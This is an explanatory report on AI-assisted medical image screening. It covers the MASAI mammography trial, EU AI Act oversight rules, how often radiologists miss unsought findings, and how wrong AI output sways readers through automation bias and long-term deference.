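The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Two readers often miss the same findings because some are faint or lie at the edge of the image. Suppose half of the 500 findings are easy, with a 90% chance that a reader notices each one, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%. At least one of two readers would notice 99% of the easy findings but only 51% of the hard ones, and the programme would catch about 338 instead of 378. If both readers always missed the same findings, the total would stay at 270.

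Working practices can weaken independence further. A second reader who can see the first one's opinion, as in MASAI, may tend to agree with it. Two readers who both see their job as finding breast cancer may both pass over an enlarged lymph node. When only one reader reports something, an arbitrator may overrule them. The figure of 378 is therefore close to the best that double reading could achieve with readers like these.

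The three shares can also affect one another. The designers of MASAI wanted the risk score to influence readers. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. But knowing that an image is low-risk might also make a reader less alert to non-target findings, and low-risk images have only one reader. The table would not reflect that effect because it uses 60% for every image.

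### What MASAI measured

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence that AI triage can be safe in breast cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

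In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just within that limit.

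That result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction, but the counts are 82 with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers at screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, count 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, with 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group.

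None of the trial's planned outcomes measured non-target findings. Suppose a woman has lymphoma, her mammogram shows enlarged lymph nodes in the armpit, and nobody reports them. Her lymphoma is not a breast cancer, so it cannot count as an interval cancer. She counts as a correct negative in the trial's accuracy figures, which slightly raises the specificity (98.5% in both groups). The other planned outcomes were the detection, type and stage of breast cancer, recalls, false positives, sensitivity, reading workload and cost-effectiveness.

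Radiologists in the trial recalled five women who turned out to have lymphoma, one in the AI group and four in the control group. Lång and colleagues left all five out of the main analysis because they were recalled for enlarged lymph nodes on both sides, not suspected breast cancer. That was sensible for a trial about breast cancer, but it removed the only non-target disease that the published reports mention.

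Five cases, split one to four, are too few to suggest that AI makes readers less likely to notice lymphoma. If both groups were equally likely to produce each case, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance three times in eight. The five cases also include only women whose nodes a radiologist noticed, so they cannot give a miss rate, which would require knowing how many women had visible nodes that went unreported.

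Researchers might still be able to find out by looking for women who were diagnosed with lymphoma after a normal screening result and checking their mammograms for enlarged nodes. The team matched participants to a regional cancer registry, which should include lymphomas as well as breast cancers, and planned to store the mammograms so others could test newer software on them. With so few cases, the comparison between the groups would probably remain uncertain.

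### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats most software that reads medical images as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

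A 2026 amendment postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick adds that AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may matter to national screening programmes.

The European Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets it limit a requirement of the Act where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already gives equivalent protection.

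Even in full force, Article 14 would not require anyone to look at the whole image. It requires human oversight of the AI system but sets no minimum number of medical images that a person must view. A clinic with an autonomous retinal tool could probably comply by having trained staff who monitor its results and can switch it off, even if they never open most of the photographs. Article 14 requires at least two people to check individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

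Article 14 may still help indirectly, because an overseer who understands a nodule tool's limits should know that the tool cannot flag a breast mass. But knowing this does not make the overseer responsible for looking at the breast.

American device law does not guarantee a human reader either, since the FDA authorised IDx-DR to work without one. England's breast screening guidance goes further than Article 14 by requiring double reading. Any duty to look beyond the target disease must come from professional standards, negligence law or the programme's own rules, which differ between countries. Lång and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet medicolegal requirements, whereas AI that reads alone faces unresolved legal and ethical questions.

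A programme that wants someone to check the whole image should therefore put that duty in its own protocol. For each range of AI scores, the protocol should state who opens the image, which parts they must look at and which listed findings they must consider. It should also say who reads the image if the software fails. In an arrangement like MASAI's, the protocol could require the radiologist who reads mammograms scored 1 to 9 to check both armpits for enlarged lymph nodes, because no second reader will look at those images.

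## How often readers miss unsought findings without AI

Radiologists may overlook a clearly visible enlarged lymph node even when a protocol tells them to check both armpits. To judge what a narrow AI tool changes, a screening programme first needs to know how often readers miss such findings without one. Researchers have measured this in experiments, where they control what readers know, and by checking old scans for findings the original reports left out.

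### The gorilla and the breast mass

Drew, Võ and Wolfe ran the best-known experiment in 2013. As *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes it, they asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules on five chest CTs, each with about ten nodules. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan, where it faded in and out over five slices. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices with the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

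The gorilla was dark, whereas nodules look bright on these scans. That probably made it harder to notice, because people more easily notice unexpected objects that resemble what they are looking for, as Hults and colleagues explain. Similarly, a reader searching for small bright spots may be more likely to overlook a dark abnormality than a bright one.

The gorilla experiment shows that an expert can look straight at something large and not notice it, but 83% is not an estimate of how often radiologists miss disease. Wolfe and colleagues, whose laboratory ran the experiment, accept that a gorilla is not a medical finding. No radiologist looks for one in a lung, even incidentally, but radiologists know that a chest scan might show a tumour outside the lungs. Wu and Wolfe add that radiologists train to detect incidental findings and may have set routines for doing so.

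The objection does not apply to the nodule-marking experiment by Williams and colleagues, because its unexpected findings were a real breast mass and real enlarged lymph nodes. After the last scan, the 50 radiologists answered questions on a computer about whether that scan had seemed different from the others, whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, and whether it showed signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three (66%) reported no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) reported no sign of enlarged nodes.

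These miss rates may be slightly too low. Two of the 17 radiologists who said yes when asked about breast cancer had also said that they noticed no other relevant findings, so the question may have prompted their answer. The rates are also imprecise. With 50 readers, the true miss rate for this breast mass could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 78%, and another scan could give a quite different rate. Hults and colleagues suggest that one reason readers missed the mass more often than the nodes is that it lay outside the chest wall, while they were searching for nodules inside it.

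Years of experience did not predict which radiologists missed the mass, even though about half of them were still in training. Success at finding nodules did not predict it either, and chest specialists did no better than the rest. Fifty readers are too few to rule out a modest advantage for experts. But Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 groups of people in which tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. A programme is therefore unlikely to solve this problem by choosing readers for their seniority or cognitive ability.

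### Instructions and ability

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists. This time they asked the radiologists to tick what they saw on a list: lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings. One radiologist missed the breast mass (3%) and three missed the enlarged nodes (10%).

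So the mass was easy to see, and radiologists had the skill to recognise it. Most of the first group missed it because they were following instructions to look for something else.

Hults and colleagues describe a similar gap outside the laboratory. In 60 patients with known lesions on MRI scans, neuroradiologists doing a routine read missed the lesions in 21 (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 (7.5%).

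The list in the second experiment told readers to check for the breast mass and the enlarged nodes, so the result does not show that a programme can reach 3% by telling its readers to look at everything. Hults and colleagues left that experiment out of their review because it did not test whether people notice the unexpected. Some of the improvement may also come from other differences between the groups. The second group had an easier job, with two scans to read and no nodules to mark one by one, and two-thirds of them were fully qualified, compared with about half of the first group. The evidence for the lymph nodes is weaker, because a fall from 30% to 10% in groups this small could just about be due to chance.

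Hults and colleagues describe an experiment with a more open instruction. Researchers told some radiologists reading abdominal CTs that the patients were liver donors and others that they were kidney donors, then asked all of them to report anything of concern. The radiologists searched more thoroughly in the organ they had been primed to think about, but did not find a significantly larger share of its abnormalities. The open instruction may have kept them from neglecting the other organ, but on average they still found only 44% of the abnormalities in the two organs together.

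A screening radiologist works somewhere between these conditions. The examination is meant to find one disease, but the radiologist is also professionally responsible for the rest of the image. How much each affects the search depends on the programme's instructions to its readers, so a miss rate from one programme may not hold in another with different instructions, even if their readers are equally skilled.

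### Satisfaction of search

The radiologists who missed the breast mass also had 11 nodules to find on the same scan, so satisfaction of search may have contributed. Researchers chose that name because they assumed readers were satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking. The name is still used, although Wolfe and colleagues note that a 1991 experiment showed this explanation to be wrong.

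Researchers at the University of Iowa have studied the effect by having radiologists read the same images twice, once unaltered and once with an artificial lung nodule added. The researchers then compare how well the radiologists detect the other abnormalities in the two versions. Because the images are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the nodule.

Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, had twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays, half of which showed an abnormality other than a nodule. Adding a nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The added nodule did not measurably change how accurately they distinguished X-rays with another abnormality from those without one, and it did not change how long they looked.

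In the group's early studies, which used X-ray film, accuracy fell. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed those studies with modern methods, they found the same fall in accuracy and also a reluctance to report, which nobody had recognised at the time. They cannot explain why accuracy no longer falls, but they suspect that changes in radiologists' training and practice contributed.

Chest CT is closer to lung screening. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, gave 70 scans to 18 radiologists in training. Half of the scans showed subtle abnormalities of various kinds. When the researchers added nodules, the readers reported fewer of these abnormalities, but they also raised fewer false alarms. (Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, found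 that computer prompts for nodules did not remove the effect on X-rays.)

Satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss another, can explain only some of the misses that matter to a screening programme. It cannot explain why a reader overlooks a breast mass on a scan with clear lungs, because there was no earlier finding.

### Seeing less and reporting less

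The Iowa experiments distinguish two kinds of error that a miss rate counts together. A reader may not see an abnormality, or may see something and judge it too doubtful or trivial to report.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, gives a way to tell these apart. In this theory, each scan gives the reader a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Scans with an abnormality tend to give stronger impressions than scans without one, but the two ranges overlap. The reader reports an abnormality whenever the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the decision threshold.

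In this theory, sensitivity is called the hit rate, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how far apart the two groups of impressions are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, the z of 50% is 0 and the z of 84% is about 1.

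A hypothetical reader with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has z values of 0.524 and −1.282, so d′ is about 1.81. If the same reader's hit rate falls to 60% and false-alarm rate to 6% after finding a nodule, the z values become 0.253 and −1.555, and d′ is still about 1.81. The reader can distinguish abnormal scans from normal ones as well as before but now has a higher threshold for reporting an abnormality.

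If the hit rate fell to 60% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, d′ would fall to about 1.53, meaning the reader is less able to tell people with the finding from people without it. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 people, 50 of whom have the finding.

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Findings reported, out of 50 | False alarms among the other 9,950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
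| At the start | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 35 | 995 |
| Reports less | 60% | 6% | 1.81 | 30 | 597 |
| Sees less | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 30 | 995 |

Both changes leave five more people with an unreported finding, but the reader who reports less spares 398 people a false alarm. Whether avoiding those false alarms justifies the five unreported findings depends on how dangerous the finding is. Wolfe and colleagues similarly point out that in screening for a rare disease, a change in the false-alarm rate affects many more people than an equal change in the miss rate, so it is better to raise d′ than simply to make readers report more.

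A programme that counts only misses cannot tell which of these readers it has, so it must also count how often readers report the finding in people who do not have it. The breast-mass experiment lacks this second count. Its first group answered questions about a single scan, which contained a mass, so nobody knows how many of them would have reported signs of breast cancer on a scan without one.

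The formula assumes that readers' impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true. It is still a useful check on claims that readers have become less observant.

### Rare findings and vague targets

Many of the most serious non-target findings are rare. In England's lung screening programme, radiologists recorded a suspicious breast lesion in about 4 of every 1,000 people. People tend to miss rare things even when they are looking for them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

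An instruction to look for "anything else" is also vague. Wolfe and colleagues tested rarity and vagueness together in their laboratory searches, using a task they call mixed hybrid search. Twelve volunteers memorised three particular objects, such as one rabbit, one truck and one spoon, and three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. They then searched hundreds of small sets of photographs, half of which contained one target, and had to say quickly and accurately whether a target was present. The particular objects stand in for the disease a radiologist is mainly looking for, and the categories for incidental findings.

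When both kinds of target were equally common, volunteers missed 9% of the particular objects and 27% of the objects that belonged to a category. Twelve volunteers then did the task with the mix of targets varied:

| Share of photograph sets with this kind of target | Particular objects missed | Objects from a category missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 37.5% |

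Making a target four times rarer roughly tripled how often volunteers missed it, whether they were looking for a particular object or any member of a category. At each level of rarity, they missed objects from a category two to three times as often as particular objects. They missed rare objects from a category most often, and that search most resembles looking for a breast mass on a lung scan.

Wolfe and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People learn from experience how long to search before giving up. If most of the targets they find are easy, they get used to finding them quickly and stop before they would have found a harder one.

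In a third version, some sets contained both kinds of target. Volunteers missed about 37% of the category objects whether or not there was also a particular object to find. Satisfaction of search would not predict this, and it fits poorly with the Iowa results. One possible reason is that the volunteers had nothing to lose by reporting whatever they saw, whereas a radiologist has to judge whether a second finding is worth reporting. Wolfe and colleagues propose checking this in existing clinical cases by comparing how often radiologists report incidental findings when the main disease is present and when it is absent.

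The experiment gives good reason to expect more misses when a finding is rare and loosely defined, but its percentages do not carry over to a clinic. Even the rarest targets appeared in one set in ten, far more often than a suspicious breast lesion appears in lung screening. The volunteers also learned after every set whether they had been right, while a radiologist who overlooks a breast mass may never find out. Both differences suggest that misses could be more common in screening. On the other hand, radiologists have years of training and spend longer on each case, which could make misses less common.

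### What routine reports leave out

Reports from ordinary clinical work avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment. Researchers often have specialists recheck old scans for one particular finding, then compare their answers with what the original radiologists wrote.

Radiology Business' *AI detects twice as many incidental lesions as radiologists* describes a study in which researchers ran software over 3,541 past chest CTs and two radiologists checked those it flagged. They confirmed 76 breast lesions that needed attention. The software had found more than twice as many as the original radiologists, so the original radiologists must have reported fewer than half. Because the two radiologists checked only flagged examinations, the study would not have counted lesions that both the software and the original radiologists missed.

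Radiologists had also missed 64.3% of the 84 breast cancers in *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT*, close to the 66% in the breast-mass experiment. The match is partly luck, because the first figure is a share of cancers on many scans and the second is a share of radiologists looking at a single scan. But the three studies used different methods, and the miss rate was above 50% in each. A programme should take seriously the possibility that its own readers miss most breast lesions on chest CT.

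The adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, appear near the bottom of many chest scans. In *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two experienced specialists re-examine low-dose chest CTs from two hospitals and label each gland as normal or abnormal. Measured against these labels by area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance, the original reports scored 0.705 at the first hospital (3,681 patients) and 0.551 at the second (779 patients).

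A rough calculation turns these areas into miss rates. If a report calls a gland either normal or abnormal, the ROC area is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If the original radiologists almost never called a normal gland abnormal, specificity would be close to 100%, and sensitivity would be about 41% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. The reports would then have left out roughly 59% and 90% of the abnormal glands.

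Not all of these omissions were mistakes. The specialists counted specks of calcium, fatty tissue and traces of earlier surgery as abnormal, along with nodules and masses. Even among adrenal masses, only up to 2–7% are cancerous or produce excess hormones, according to figures that Wang and colleagues cite. A radiologist might notice a speck of calcium and decide that it was not worth mentioning, and the report would not show whether they had missed it or left it out on purpose. The same doubt applies to an example from Hults and colleagues, in which only about a quarter of CT reports mentioned an extra rib.

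The choice of cases can also make readers look more accurate than they were. Wang and colleagues had another set of scans, for which the original reports had an ROC area of 0.889, but part of that set came from patients selected because their reports mentioned an adrenal abnormality. Selecting patients this way leaves out those whose abnormality nobody reported.

Radiologists can be accurate overall and still miss most cases of a particular finding. Orenstein, in *The Gorilla in the Room*, quotes Michael Bruno, a professor of radiology, who says that radiologists get it right about 97% of the time. If 4 in 1,000 lung scans show a suspicious breast lesion and readers miss two-thirds of them, that adds fewer than 3 errors per 1,000 scans, or about 0.3 percentage points. An increase that small would be hard to see in an overall error rate, so a programme has to calculate its miss rate only among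 people who have the finding.

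## How wrong AI output sways readers

Readers working without AI miss many findings that narrow tools are not built to detect. Using such a tool could make this worse if readers assume an unmarked image is normal. Researchers have instead mostly studied cases where the tool gets its own target wrong, for example by leaving a breast cancer unmarked on a mammogram.

Those experiments are only indirect evidence about non-target findings. A reader may have good reason to trust a mammography tool about breast cancer, but may also know that a nodule tool cannot flag a breast mass and so ignore the lack of a mark there. The experiments do show whether a missing or misplaced mark can change what experts report.

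### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

In *Automation bias in action*, a Nottingham study, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes. They first read without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial program that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer.

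Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI had missed 14 of those cancers. Without the AI, the median reader found 71% of the 14, or ten cancers. When the same readers later viewed the same images with the AI, the median fell to 39%, or five to six cancers.

Wrong marks did not have the same effect. The AI falsely flagged 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer, and the readers' median specificity on those 14 rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of them, a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman without the AI, but only two would have after seeing its marks. Perhaps the low scores reassured readers about something they had already found suspicious.

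With AI, readers recalled fewer women in both groups, those with missed cancers and those with false flags. A higher threshold for recall would produce this pattern even if the AI had no influence on particular cases. The study design does not rule this out because readers always worked without AI first, so any other change between rounds, such as their familiarity with the test, would be counted as an effect of AI.

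Two things suggest that the order of the readings did not cause the effect. Readers who remembered some of the mammograms would probably have repeated their earlier answers, which would make the effect look smaller. And a general change in the readers should have appeared on every kind of case, but eye tracking showed changes only where the AI was wrong, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. A study that randomised the order would still be more convincing. Hall also lists limits that the researchers acknowledge: they tested one company's software, they had few normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unflagged, and the readers had little experience of working with AI.

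The choice of cases matters most for anyone applying the result. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms because the researchers deliberately included many of its errors, and it missed 35% of the cancers. A fall of 32 percentage points on missed cancers is therefore not a fall of 32 points in a programme's sensitivity. The overall effect depends on three quantities:

change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × g − m × L

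Here m is the share of cancers the tool misses, L is the drop in readers' detection rate for those cancers, and g is the rise in their detection rate for the cancers it flags. The table shows how large g must be, when L is 32 percentage points, for readers to detect as many cancers overall with the tool as without it.

| Share of cancers the tool misses | Rise needed in detection of flagged cancers |
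|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 8.0 points |
| 35%, as in the Nottingham test set | 17.2 points |

When an AI tool misses few cancers, its benefits can easily outweigh the harm it does on the ones it misses. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI than without it. A week after the Nottingham results appeared, the same journal published a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that AI raised the general radiologists' cancer detection to about the specialists' level. This finding is compatible with the Nottingham results because it covers the AI's overall effect, while they cover its errors.

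For non-target findings, however, m is essentially 100%, because the tool flags them only by accident. If the absence of marks made readers even slightly less likely to report a breast mass on a lung scan, the tool would bring almost no gain to offset that loss. Taib and colleagues did not test whether the absence of marks has this effect.

### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

Dratsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that wrong advice could affect even very experienced readers. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists gave 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of what a breast image shows and how suspicious it is. Beside each mammogram they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the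 radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for each level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, did better than the others but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A screening programme therefore can't count on senior readers to overrule the software every time it is wrong.

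These falls look far larger than the one in Nottingham, but they measure something else. The radiologists had suggestions for the readings in both columns, and the correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first. Without an unaided reading of the same mammograms, nobody can say how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated wrongly anyway. A wrong category also does not always mean a wrong decision, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step.

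A study by a team in Milan comes closer to separating these effects. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone and then, at least a month later, with AI advice. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, an error small enough to be plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases. With only six readers, the exact share is unreliable, but it suggests that specialists often keep to their own judgement when the advice is wrong.

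### Agreeing with an error and being changed by it

A reader and a tool can independently make the same mistake because the image is hard to interpret. To find out whether the tool caused the reader's mistake, researchers need to know what that reader concludes without the tool.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had that information. Eight pathologists examined digital microscope slides from 658 lung pathology cases, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. The researchers randomised which pathologists used AI first. The AI displayed a wrong answer in only 120 of the 5,264 aided readings, or 2.3%. Those 120 readings ended as follows:

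- In 81, the pathologist gave the AI's wrong answer but had also been wrong when reading alone.
- In 12, the pathologist gave the AI's wrong answer despite being right when reading alone.
- In 26, the pathologist gave the correct answer.
- In the remaining one, the pathologist gave a different wrong answer.

The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 readings, or 78%. In 81 of those, the pathologist had done no better without AI, so counting all 93 as automation bias would greatly exaggerate its effect.

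Comparing the 12 with all 5,264 readings, or even with the 120, can understate the AI's influence, because AI can only turn a right answer into a wrong one if the pathologist would have been right alone. At most 39 of the 120 readings meet that condition: the 12, the 26 and the single remaining case. So when pathologists were right alone and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer at least 31% of the time. That is close to the share in Milan, but the tasks differ too much for the match to mean much.

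The AI may not have caused all 12 of those changes, because people who read the same slide twice do not always reach the same answer. Another 20 readings went from right to wrong with AI but did not meet the researchers' definition of harm from adopting an AI error. With AI, 477 readings went from wrong to right.

A tool can improve overall accuracy even when reviewers miss most of its errors. Comparing the changes in each direction shows that the tool clearly did not make the pathologists worse, but they caught 26 of its 120 errors (22%). That catch rate is the relevant figure for anyone relying on human review to catch the tool's errors.

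Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how often wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct assessment under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. AI improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct assessment in about 7% of cases. Earlier research on medical decision software, mostly outside imaging, found rates of 6% to 11%.

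Half of the readings had a time limit. The limit did not make experts abandon correct assessments more often, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less. Screening readers also work quickly, so an experiment without time pressure may understate how far a wrong output can sway them. Neither pathology study asked participants to look for anything outside the AI's task.

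### Whether readers trust AI too little

An AI tool can sometimes mislead even a reader who does not trust it too much. Suppose a reader thinks a faint shadow has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the tool leaves the shadow unmarked, the chance falls to about 3%, provided the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the reader's. Deciding against recall could then be sensible, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A test set full of AI errors contains many cases where trusting the tool leads to a mistake and few where it would have helped.

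Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that readers give AI too little weight across all kinds of cases taken together. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various conditions. They were shown the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

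In one study, an AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their average performance. The radiologists shifted their own estimates towards the AI's, becoming more accurate when it was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their performance.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

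An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. A patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, raising the chance to 31%. The AI's output, taken alone, would also multiply the odds by 4. But that output is based largely on the same shadow, so once the radiologist has seen the shadow, the output should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

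| How the radiologist uses the AI | Odds | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Combines it correctly | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Treats it as independent | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Treats it as independent but gives it too little weight (× 2 instead of × 4) | 8 to 9 | 47% |

The radiologist who counts the shadow twice ends up further from the correct 40% than the one who ignores the AI. Giving the AI too little weight partly makes up for the double counting here, but it will not always do so. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI too little weight can never make it harmful on average if that is the reader's only mistake, whereas double counting can make a reader worse off than having no AI.

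This is consistent with the Nottingham result, because readers can give AI too little weight overall and still repeat some of its errors. The displays also differed. Agarwal's radiologists saw a percentage for each condition, while the Nottingham readers saw marks on suspicious regions. People may respond differently to a low percentage than to an unmarked breast.

Readers should give an AI tool's output practically no weight when judging findings the tool was not built to detect. If a nodule detector marks nothing, for example, that should not make a reader any less suspicious of a breast mass. Evidence that radiologists give AI too little weight on its own targets is therefore little reassurance that they won't give it too much on other findings.

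Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, since radiologists are so poor at combining the AI's output with their own judgement. Screening programmes should be careful with that advice because the calculation covers conditions that the AI assesses. A patient whose scan goes only to a narrow tool also loses the chance that someone will notice anything else.

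AI's effect also varies widely between readers, which averages do not show. Researchers compared how accurately 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI, and found that it made some more accurate and others less accurate. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI and accuracy without AI did not predict who would benefit.

Research on older detection software suggests the opposite. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis in which that software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. If that holds more widely, a programme could worsen its best readers' performance while its average stays level.

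Chance can produce a similar pattern, however. A radiologist who does unusually well on a set of cases without AI has probably been a little lucky, and will tend to do less well on the same cases the second time, with or without AI. In the comparison of 140 radiologists, skill appeared to predict the effect of AI when the researchers measured both on the same cases, but not when they used separate cases. A programme that wants to know which of its readers AI helps should therefore measure skill and the effect of AI on separate cases.

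Some readers are warier of AI than of a colleague. Chu (2025) reports in *AI-enhanced mammogram readings are better, but ignored* that an analysis of a trial by Sweden's Karolinska Institute found that radiologists trusted their colleagues' judgement of mammograms far more than the AI's, even when the AI was much more accurate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an advantage of this wariness. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

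Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. So part of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any second opinion.

### Years of working with the same tool

Reader studies last a few sessions, but a programme may use the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system that had introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans of patients whose doctors already suspected a clot. When the AI detected one, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Otherwise the scan kept its place and showed a grey symbol.

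In the first year, radiologists reported no clot on 30% of the scans that the AI had flagged. By the second year, that share had fallen to 12%, and it then levelled off.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that this could be learning or automation bias. Radiologists may have seen that flags they had doubted turned out to be right, or they may have stopped questioning the flags. The rejection rate alone cannot show which happened, because that depends on how many flags were correct.

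The fall in rejections from 30 to 12 of every 100 flags could look like learning or deference, depending on how many flags were correct. If 88 were correct, radiologists must have dismissed at least 18 real clots in the first year but could have been right every time later, which would look like learning. If only 70 were correct, they could have been right every time in the first year but must have accepted at least 18 false alarms later, which would look like deference.

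An independent check of a sample of scans from each year could settle the question. Follow-up scans are a poor substitute. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and those patients are unlikely to be typical. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, neither found one on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

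A change in workload also complicates both explanations. The number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, and busier radiologists may have had less time to dispute a flag. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the AI arrived, which is reassuring, but they are a crude measure of whether radiologists accepted more false alarms.

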